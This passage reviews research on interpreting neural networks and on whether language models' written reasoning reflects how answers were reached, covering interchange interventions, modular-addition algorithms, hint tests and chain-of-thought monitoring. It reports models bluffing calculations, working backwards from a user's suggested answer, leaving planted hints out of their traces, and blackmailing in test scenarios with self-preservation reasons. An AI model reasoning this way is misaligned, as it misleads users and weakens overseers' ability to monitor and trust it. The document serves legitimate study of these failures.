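Suppose researchers suspect that a model uses the mixed procedure. This procedure has an internal variable that records whether the fraction is on the list of four. It strikes if the value is yes and divides if it is no. The researchers guess which activations store this variable. They run the model on 16/64, where the value should be yes, and save those activations. Then they run it on 56/61, where the value should be no, but overwrite the activations with the saved ones. If they are right about both the procedure and the activations, the model now strikes out the sixes and answers 5. A model that always divides has no such variable, so it should still answer 56/61, unless the overwritten activations affect its answer in some other way.

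This is called an interchange intervention. Call the fraction the model has to answer x, and the fraction that supplies the saved value x′. The interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of tested pairs (x, x′) for which

N(x, h ← h(x′)) = A(x, v ← v(x′)).

The right side is the algorithm's answer to x when its variable v takes the value it would have for x′. The left side is the network's answer to x when the activations h, which supposedly store v, take the values they have for x′.

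The theory behind this test is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's states can be mapped to the algorithm's states so that interventions on the two always have matching effects. Changing the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same outcome as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the algorithm. An IIA of 100% on a sample of swaps is evidence that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

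A high IIA can still be misleading if most swaps make no difference. Suppose a model always divides, and researchers test the mixed procedure on all 360 × 360 = 129,600 pairs of fractions, overwriting activations that don't affect the model's answer. The mixed procedure predicts a changed answer only when x is one of the 356 ordinary fractions and x′ is one of the four lucky ones, which happens in 1,424 pairs. In all the others it predicts the correct value, which is what the model gives. The mixed procedure therefore gets an IIA of 98.9%, even though the model doesn't use it. Researchers could avoid this by testing only pairs for which the rival algorithms predict different answers.

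Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made swaps of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the network, with 30 million units called features. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For each prompt, they graphed how the active features influence each other and the answer. They treated the graph as a hypothesis and tested it by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

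In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model works out the state and uses it to find the capital. But the graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin. The two-step inference and the shortcut both contributed to the answer, so there may be no single procedure that the model used.

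### Two ways to add hours on a clock

Networks that do the same task perfectly can also differ. The best-known example is modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that some small networks do this by placing the numbers around a circle and adding them by rotation, much as the hand of a clock does.

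Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add numbers from 0 to 58, with sums that start again at 0 after 58. Some networks used the rotation method, called Clock in the paper. Others used a method called Pizza, which also places the numbers around a circle but then takes the point halfway between the two inputs. On an ordinary clock face, the halfway points for all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The network can therefore find the sum from which line the halfway point is on, or which slice of the pizza it is in.

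Both methods give every possible answer c a score and choose the highest. For inputs a and b, the scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, or a multiple of it. Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum. But the Pizza score has an extra factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. On a 12-hour clock, it is 1 for 3 + 3 and only 0.26 for 10 + 3. For 1 + 7 it is 0, because the two numbers are opposite each other and the halfway point is the centre, which lies on every line.

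Zhong and colleagues used this difference to identify the method. They compared Model B, a standard small network that can vary how much weight it gives to each input, with Model A, which cannot.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of slightly changing a and slightly changing b | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| How much the correct answer's score varies when a − b is fixed, compared with its overall variation | 0.17 | 0.85 |
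| Accuracy when the network keeps only its three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

All three results suggest that Model A uses Pizza and Model B uses Clock. Pizza uses the inputs only through their average, so a small change to either one has the same effect. The correct answer's score depends mainly on the distance between the inputs, and the method works poorly for inputs that are nearly opposite each other on the circle. Model A compensates by running several copies of the method on differently arranged circles, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. It gets 32.8% of the sums right with only one circle and 100% with all six.

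When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle in Model A, the Pizza formula also explained more of the variation in the scores, about 99% compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Someone who had tried only the Clock formula might have thought 75% was a reasonable fit for an imperfect network. The tests were convincing because they compared the Clock formula with a specific alternative.

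Researchers have not yet described all the rival procedures. Zhong and colleagues found that only 34% of the one-layer networks they trained arranged the numbers in clear circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others used different arrangements, such as lines or more complicated curves, and the paper leaves the algorithms behind them for future work.

A complete Clock or Pizza network can get all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums right. The choice of method affects the score only if something interferes with the computation, such as noise or the loss of some circles.

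### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once, according to Lindsey and colleagues. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other finds the last digit, using features that act as a memorised table of one-digit sums. These features respond to a 6 and a 9 and indicate that the answer ends in 5. The model combines the two results and answers 95.

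When the researchers asked the model how it had got this answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The graph for its answer showed no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process, which need not match those explanations.

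The two procedures can fail in different ways. If the model picks the number with the correct last digit that is nearest to its estimate, it's right whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the sum. With an estimate of 89, it would answer 85. The school method uses no estimate, but someone who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85. A marker who saw only the 85 couldn't tell which procedure had produced it, and one who relied on the model's explanation would look for a mistake in carrying.

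The last-digit features are also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one example, the model had to complete the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the model needed 36 + 59 again to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. This supports counting sums and publication years as partly the same process, which would be hard to guess from the prompts. A success rate measured only on written sums would miss some cases where the model uses this process.

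Other studies describe addition differently. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) found that a one-layer network trained on addition processes each digit position in a separate stream, uses different algorithms for different positions, and does badly on a rare kind of sum. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) claims that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons respond to simple numerical patterns. For example, it classifies one neuron as responding to results between 4 and 6, and this neuron most strongly promotes the answer 5. But Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that three mid-sized language models place numbers on a helix, a curve like a coiled spring, and add them with the Clock algorithm.

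These accounts may all be correct for the models they describe. They could also describe the same kind of computation at different levels, since neurons that each respond to a pattern might together carry out a rotation. The difference matters for predicting errors, because separate heuristics could fail on particular numbers, whereas an error in the rotation would probably affect many sums in a regular way.

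### Calculating, bluffing and working backwards

In another set of examples, Lindsey and colleagues compared the model's written working with its internal computation. One problem required the square root of 64, and the graph showed the model computing it. When the researchers varied the answer that the user suggested, the model's written working sometimes included hesitation, but the model always found the square root to be 8 and ended with the correct answer.

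A second problem required the cosine of 23423, which is hard to work out without a calculator. The model wrote down a value, but the graph showed no sign of a calculation, which looks like bluffing. It is harder to show that a calculation is missing than to confirm one that researchers can find and disturb. Lindsey and colleagues say the model might be computing something their method can't detect, or choosing likelier digits because cosines are often close to 1 or −1.

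In the third case, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The graph showed that the model worked backwards. It divided the suggested 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by, and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the model's written steps consistently led to the new one.

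The cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.755, so 0.8 is correct to one decimal place, and a marker checking that step might reasonably accept it. But working backwards from a user's suggested answer is only as reliable as the suggestion, which is why changing the suggestion was a useful test. If users suggest the right answer 70% of the time, a model that always works backwards from their suggestions will be right about 70% of the time, however competent its working looks.

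These are hand-picked successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only a small part of what the model does. The method also doesn't explain why the model paid attention to the user's suggestion. In almost every prompt they examined, several mechanisms contributed to the answer. A developer therefore can't yet use graphs like these to identify the procedure behind each of a thousand answers and count how often each procedure succeeds.

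Claude 3.5 Haiku is also much less capable than current models. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow. They list incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

The standard tests can fail to single out one algorithm, even for a very small network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network is small enough to search exhaustively for explanations.

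XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in several ways. One can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. Both procedures always give the right answer, but their intermediate steps differ. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such formulas that a network of this depth could implement.

They tested two common research strategies. The first looks for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers on its own, and then interprets its neurons. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for mappings from it to the network that have an IIA of 100%. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 such mappings, with at least one for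 each.

A single neuron can be read as computing two different functions. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. If we count activations above 0.3 as "yes", the neuron computes "at least one input is 1". If we count only those above 0.7, it computes "both inputs are 1". These activations give no reason to prefer either threshold, and each choice allows further choices in the next layer.

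Larger networks made the problem worse. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the small final part alone.

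These totals overstate the problem for someone who only wants a success rate. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but location doesn't affect how often an algorithm is right. The XOR formulas also all give the same answers for all four inputs, so each scores 100%. The ambiguity becomes serious when the candidates agree on every case the researchers tested but disagree on the cases that matter. This could happen with the two procedures for fractions when the fractions have more digits.

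### When the mapping does the work

In the XOR experiment, researchers interpreted individual neurons or small groups. Networks often spread information over many neurons, so other methods look for a variable in combinations of activations. They use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers. Researchers swap part of the new list and convert the list back to activations. They usually train the map on examples, adjusting it until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

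Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The two most important of the proof's further assumptions are that no two inputs leave a layer in exactly the same state, and that every possible output can be obtained from some state of each layer. The first means that a layer's state identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can compute the algorithm's variable from that state even if the network never computed it. The second ensures that the map can always convert the result of a swap into a state that leads to the predicted answer.

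If a teacher could decode a pupil's doodles with any codebook, even one written after seeing them, the teacher could read the doodles as correct working for any problem. But that working would come from the codebook.

This also happens in practice. In one of Sutter and colleagues' tasks, a network receives two pairs of items and has to determine whether either both pairs match or neither does. They trained a small network to over 99% accuracy on this task, then measured the IIA for the algorithm that checks each pair separately and compares the results. With a linear map, which can only do something like rotate the list of activations, the IIA fell substantially in the third layer. With a more complicated, non-linear map, it was close to perfect in every layer. The non-linear map even reached over 80% on an untrained network with random settings.

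The results for language models were more extreme. The models had to complete sentences such as "Ann and Bob found a coin, and Bob gave it to", where the right answer is "Ann". The proposed algorithm checks which of the two names is repeated and answers with the other one. Sutter and colleagues tested models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but with non-linear maps the algorithm reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. The randomly initialised models couldn't do the task, so they can't have been using the algorithm to do it. The proof assumes that the network solves the task, so these results show that the problem also occurs in networks the proof doesn't cover.

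### Can stricter tests rule out the extra explanations?

An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the largest language model, the IIA with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance during training, whereas a sufficiently complicated map scored almost perfectly throughout. The linear result therefore seems to reflect the model more closely, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify this impression. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they can partly learn the task too. Allowing only linear maps avoids many false discoveries, but it could also miss real variables, because there is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly.

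Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation still didn't single one out in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They think stricter forms of causal abstraction are more promising. These would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states, or require researchers to show that the parts it leaves out have no effect.

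Researchers can also require the mapping to work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and its IIA was low on sentences with other names. This is a good reason to reject the map, since the proposed algorithm should work for any name. But the same kind of map succeeded on new sentences with familiar names. Researchers therefore have to say how new the inputs must be, which is much like choosing a range of evaluation.

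Méloux and colleagues also consider dropping the requirement of a single correct explanation and asking only whether an explanation helps people predict and control the network. This standard suits a developer who wants to know how often a procedure will succeed. An explanation that correctly predicts a model's errors on new fractions is useful even if another explanation predicts the same errors. But the standard may not satisfy someone who wants to credit or blame the model for its reasoning, because two explanations can make the same predictions when only one of them describes a sensible method.

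The Clock and Pizza study comes closest to combining these tests. It used formulas fixed in advance and checked them against several kinds of evidence, including which sums failed when part of the network was removed. It gave good reasons for choosing between two algorithms, though it didn't rule out every other one.

### When do two models use the same algorithm?

Lyons's rule groups reasoning processes by their complete algorithm and parameters, so it needs both good evidence about a network and a fact about when two algorithms are the same. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no equivalence relation between programs captures the common idea of an algorithm as what different programs for it share.

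A pupil can simplify 16/64 by dividing both numbers by 16, or by halving both numbers four times. A teacher who only wants to know whether the pupil understands common factors might treat these as the same method, but they are different methods for someone interested in speed or errors. If each round of division goes wrong 5% of the time and the pupil never corrects a mistake, the first method succeeds 95% of the time and the second 81%.

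Computer scientists have precise definitions of "the same algorithm" for particular purposes. *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007) counts two algorithms as equivalent only if they have the same states and starting states, use the same vocabulary and labels, and behave the same way in every possible situation. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) treats an algorithm as a set of records of what happens when a program runs, so two differently written programs can express the same algorithm. Neither definition specifies how much detail a description of a neural network should include.

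Zhong and colleagues treat Clock and Pizza as different algorithms for modular addition, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) claims that both are versions of a single algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 5 is the only whole number from 0 to 11 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. In the networks, each group of neurons raises the scores of answers at roughly regular intervals, and several groups with different intervals together pick out one answer.

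Other researchers want more detail. One step of Pizza doubles an angle, and Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by listing what the relevant layer does for every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this treats the layer as a black box, and tries to explain how the layer doubles the angle. Lyons would presumably need this explanation too, since he wants descriptions that go down to operations the hardware carries out directly.

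However, describing a neural network at the lowest level removes distinctions that matter. At that level, a typical network multiplies and adds numbers in the same fixed pattern whether it is finding a square root or working backwards from a user's suggestion. If that pattern is the algorithm, almost everything a model does belongs to one process type, and that type's reliability is just the model's overall accuracy. To distinguish calculating from working backwards, we have to describe the computation in terms of features or similar units, which is the level at which the competing explanations arise.

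Under Lyons's test, two abilities have separate mechanisms if damage could remove one without the other. The test is of some help here, because researchers can damage a network precisely and then undo the damage. But it may divide the process too finely, for example when a model has memorised facts separately. If someone can disable the features for 6 + 9 and leave those for 9 + 9 intact, the two sums might count as separate algorithms. To treat them as one lookup table, researchers have to decide which features belong to the same table.

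A marker can sometimes avoid these decisions, because candidate procedures that give the same answers on every fraction the model will face get the same score. If the model will face longer fractions too, an interchange intervention could help the marker choose between dividing and the mixed procedure. But testing the model on longer fractions could also help, and it doesn't require finding any variable inside the network.

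## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

Anyone can read a reasoning trace, while finding a procedure inside a network takes a lot of work and can leave several explanations possible. But Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it had added 36 and 59 didn't match what Lindsey and colleagues found in the network. A marker who wants to score the procedure therefore needs to know how far to trust the trace. Researchers call a trace faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. They have several tests of faithfulness, which don't all measure the same thing.

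### Valid steps, real causes and accurate reports

A marker would like a trace to have valid steps, cause the answer, and report what caused it. Each of these can fail while the other two hold. The table shows three ways a model could get from 16/64 to 1/4.

| How the model gets 1/4 | Are the steps valid? | Does the trace cause the answer? | Does the trace report the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It strikes out the sixes in writing and reads off what is left | No | Yes | Yes |
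| It divides both numbers by 16 internally, then writes the division out | Yes | No | Yes |
| It works back from a user's suggestion to the factor 16, then divides in writing | Yes | Yes | No |

The trace accurately describes a bad method in the first case and a good one in the second, though in the second the model would have answered 1/4 without writing anything. In the third, the user has said the answer is probably 1/4. The model divides 64 by 4 to get 16, writes that 16 is the greatest common factor, and takes its answer from the division. Every line is true and the model needs them all, but the trace leaves out how the model got the 16. If the fraction had been 16/68 and the user had again suggested 1/4, the same procedure would have given a "common factor" of 17, which doesn't divide 16.

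A marker who only checks the steps will notice the problem in the first case and miss the other two.

### Planting a hint

To test whether a trace reports what caused the answer, researchers have to know at least one of the causes, and the easiest way is to supply it themselves. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
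2. Ask again with a hint that favours a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the traces in these cases mention the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could take an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and write a rationalisation for it, as *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts. Chen and colleagues tested newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Chen's team planted six types of hint in questions from two standard tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had influenced its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

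Young then tried the same six types of hint on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its share better than its size did. A keyword search also found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment in their final answers, but final answers may simply contain less detail.

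These percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as a mention. In earlier work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Zaman and Srivastava's automatic judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions.

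The percentages also don't show how often the hint changes an answer. Suppose a hint changes 10 of one model's 100 answers, and the model mentions the hint in its reasoning for four of them. The same hint changes 50 of another model's 100 answers, and that model mentions it for 30. The second model mentions the hint at a higher rate, 60% compared with 40%, but it gives 20 answers with an unreported cause, while the first gives six.

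### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Few real questions come with a planted hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, therefore looked for unreported causes of models' answers to ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes/no questions that differ only in the order of the things compared, so the right answer is yes for one question and no for the other.

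One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these traces, the stated reason was that places on different continents aren't south of each other in any meaningful sense. Each trace looks reasonable on its own, and the inconsistency is visible only when the two are compared.

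Arcuschin and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question. They counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, it favored yes or favored no on questions of that kind, and it did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that bias. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of the pairs, the highest rate among the 15 models they tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget was unfaithful on two pairs, or 0.04%.

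That doesn't necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues' result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the two percentages have different denominators. Chen and colleagues divided by the number of answers that a hint had influenced, while Arcuschin and colleagues divided by the total number of pairs, and for most of those pairs nothing may have pushed the model towards a wrong answer.

A model can also do well on this measure by declining to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly more unfaithful with a much larger reasoning budget, partly because it declined less often for lack of information.

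Contradictory answers don't prove that the model chose yes or no first and argued for it afterwards. Changing the order of a question might change which facts the model recalls, and those facts might lead it to a different answer. This could explain about half of the unfaithful pairs, in which the facts changed but the style of argument didn't. In a further 18% or so, the model used the same facts but argued differently, so a change in recall can't be the explanation.

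The same study examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest. One problem asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one example for n = 2, which failed, and wrote that after "careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any n from 2 upwards. The answer is correct, but one failed example doesn't prove it. The bad inference alone wouldn't make the trace unfaithful, because the model may have reached its conclusion that way. The trace is misleading because the model claimed to have examined the constraints carefully, and the trace contains no such examination.

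### Interfering with the trace

Researchers test whether a trace causes the answer by changing the trace. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues truncated the traces of Claude models, inserted mistakes into them and reworded them. Young reports that the effect on the answers varied substantially between tasks.

Suppose a model has just written that the greatest common factor of 16 and 64 is 16. A researcher could do any of the following.

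- Delete the trace, or replace it with three dots, and ask for the answer at once. If the model still answers 1/4, it didn't need the trace.
- Change the factor to 8 and let the model continue. A model that relies on this line should get 2/8, while one that has recalled the answer will still write 1/4.
- Reword the line without changing its meaning. If the answer changes, the model was relying on something in the wording that a reader wouldn't notice.

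If a researcher inserts a mistake into the written reasoning and the answer doesn't change, the result is hard to interpret. The mistake may have had no effect on the model's answer, or the model may have corrected it, for example by using the larger common factor 16 instead of 8.

Inserted sentences can also have little effect because they don't fit the reasoning around them. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns into a model's reasoning in scenarios where it might threaten to expose private information. Handwritten sentences made little difference to how often the model went through with the threat. Sentences with similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had a much larger effect, and some stopped the threats entirely. Studies that use handwritten edits may therefore underestimate how much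 a trace affects what the model does.

Whether a model needs its trace also depends on the problem. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) had models answer more than 30,000 questions without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people a little over three minutes, and the question length at which models succeed half the time has doubled roughly every year for six years. A current model can presumably simplify 16/64 without writing anything, so finding that it doesn't need its trace there is weak evidence about whether it needs one for a problem that takes people an hour.

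A model can also need to write a trace that doesn't describe its reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) points out that producing the text involves further computation, which may be what the model needs.

### Which sentences change the answer?

Deleting a whole trace doesn't show which parts of it matter. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the importance of single sentences by running the model many times from the same point. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

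For a sentence S, they kept everything before it and generated 100 rollouts that continue after S and 100 in which the model writes a new sentence in its place. From the second group they kept only those in which the new sentence means something different. They then compared how often each final answer occurred:

importance(S) = sum over all answers a of p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here q(a) is the share of rollouts with S that end in answer a, and p(a) is the share without it. If each answer is equally common in both groups, the importance is 0. Suppose the model answers 19 in 80% of the rollouts with S and 40% of those without it, and otherwise answers 20. The importance is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38.

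One of the problems asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. The model's early reasoning was leading to 20. Its chance of a correct answer rose sharply after the 13th sentence, which introduced the plan to convert the number to decimal first. The conversion gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits.

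Earlier studies often estimated a sentence's importance by interrupting the model after it and forcing an answer. This method misses the importance of the 13th sentence, because at that point the model has a better plan but hasn't carried it out. Across all the traces, forced answers made calculations look most important, while resampling gave more weight to sentences that make a plan or reconsider an earlier step. Once the plan to convert to decimal is in place, the model will usually do the arithmetic, so removing one line of arithmetic changes little.

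For the same reason, a sentence can score low even if the model used it. Suppose a model writes "divide both numbers by 16" and gets 1/4. If it would have halved both numbers four times without that sentence, it would still have gotten 1/4, so the sentence scores 0 even though the model did divide by 16. Resampling shows what tends to happen from a given point, which is useful for estimating reliability, but the process token is what happened this time. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully deal with cases where several routes would have led to the same answer.

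A model may write a deleted idea again a few lines later, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared. In a test scenario where four models resorted to blackmail, some sentences in the traces gave self-preservation as a reason. These sentences were easy to remove, and removing them hardly affected how often the models blackmailed, whereas removing plans had a larger effect. They conclude that the self-preservation sentences are more like rationalisations than causes. This is good evidence about the sentences, but a tendency towards self-preservation could still influence the network without appearing in the text.

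### Is leaving out a hint a false report?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests don't distinguish unfaithful traces from incomplete ones. A huge number of influences affect a network's computation, and any readable account has to leave most of them out. A trace that doesn't mention the hint may still accurately describe other things that mattered.

They support this with three kinds of evidence, mostly from small models. First, they took traces that hadn't mentioned the hint and replaced them with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so at least some of these traces affected the answer.

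They also sampled many traces for each question. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the professor hint was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the model tends to leave the hint out for brevity. But if each trace has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is 89%, and a marker usually has just one trace to read. In Young's account of Chen and colleagues' study, traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, which also counts against brevity as a general explanation.

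Their third method separates two ways a hint can affect the answer. The direct effect is the change in the probability of the hinted answer when researchers add the hint to the question but keep the original trace. The indirect effect is the change when they keep the original question but swap in the trace the model wrote after seeing the hint. If the probability starts at 10%, rises to 30% with only the hint added, and rises to 50% with only the trace swapped, the direct effect is 20 points and the indirect effect is 40. With the professor hint, all the small models showed an indirect effect, even though the traces didn't mention the professor.

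Macar and colleagues studied 40 traces in which a model had followed a professor's wrong suggestion without mentioning it. They gave the model the same questions without this hint, along with the first part of each trace, and let it finish. The more of the trace it received, the more often it chose the wrong answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The model also wrote "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, 30% less often when a hint was present. The hint seems to affect the answer through many small choices about which facts to bring up and when to check them, which Macar and colleagues call "nudged reasoning".

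Both studies show that a trace can cause the answer without mentioning the hint, but they don't show that the trace reports what caused the answer, which is what the hint test is meant to check. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission isn't automatically a false report, and no one expects a pupil to write down everything that influenced an answer. But some omissions hide which type of process produced the answer. If a model adopts whatever the professor suggests and its trace leaves this out, a marker who reads only the trace will score the answer as independent reasoning.

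### What the answer rests on

In philosophy, the basing relation is the relation between a belief and the evidence that actually sustains it. Comesaña's rule presupposes this relation because it sorts processes into types by the evidence a belief is based on. If we treat a model's answer like a belief, we can test what the answer is based on by removing evidence and checking whether the answer changes.

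Someone can get an answer from one source and keep it for a different reason. A pupil might copy 1/4 from a neighbour, then check it by dividing, ready to drop it if the division gave another result. The answer then depends on the division, although it came from the neighbour. A model could treat a hint the same way, and failing to mention the hint would then be fairly harmless, because the model would reject bad suggestions. The hint test mostly excludes such cases, since it counts only answers that changed to the one the hint suggested.

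Nudged reasoning is harder to classify. The answer rests on the written reasons, but the model settled on those reasons partly because of the hint. This raises Weatherson's question of where a process begins. The marker has to consider how often such reasons lead to true conclusions and, if the process begins with the hint, how often such hints are right.

Removing evidence can fail to reveal what an answer is based on when the answer has two bases and either is enough on its own. A pupil who remembers that 16/64 is 1/4 and also divides correctly will still give that answer if only one of the two goes wrong. Testing the memory and the division one at a time would therefore suggest that the answer depends on neither.

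### Using an explanation to predict other answers

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Other models then predicted the first model's answer about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

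(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack.

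But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle against taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to make the car swerve into the men. This is worse than leaving out a reason, because the principle it cited would have led to the same choice both times.

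This test suits a marker who wants to know how often a procedure succeeds, because it checks whether the explanation holds for other cases. The marker also has to choose how much those cases can differ from the original. Mayne and colleagues used cases that differed in at most two features, and an explanation that holds for these may fail for cases that differ more.

### Are traces becoming less informative?

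Developers also use traces for monitoring, in which a person or another model reads them for signs of harmful behaviour. The trace doesn't need to be a complete account of the reasoning for this purpose. A trace that includes a plan to cheat is useful to a monitor even if it omits how the model does arithmetic.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's traces were less informative to monitors than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This result comes largely from adversarial tests, and OpenAI's other evaluations found Astra less likely overall to violate safety and security restrictions. The result therefore mainly concerns what the traces would reveal if the model misbehaved, and it doesn't measure how well they describe ordinary problem-solving.

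Davies and Bearman report related concerns at other developers. Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning traces remain legible and informative. Anthropic continues to find some unfaithful reasoning in its tests, but less in more powerful models.

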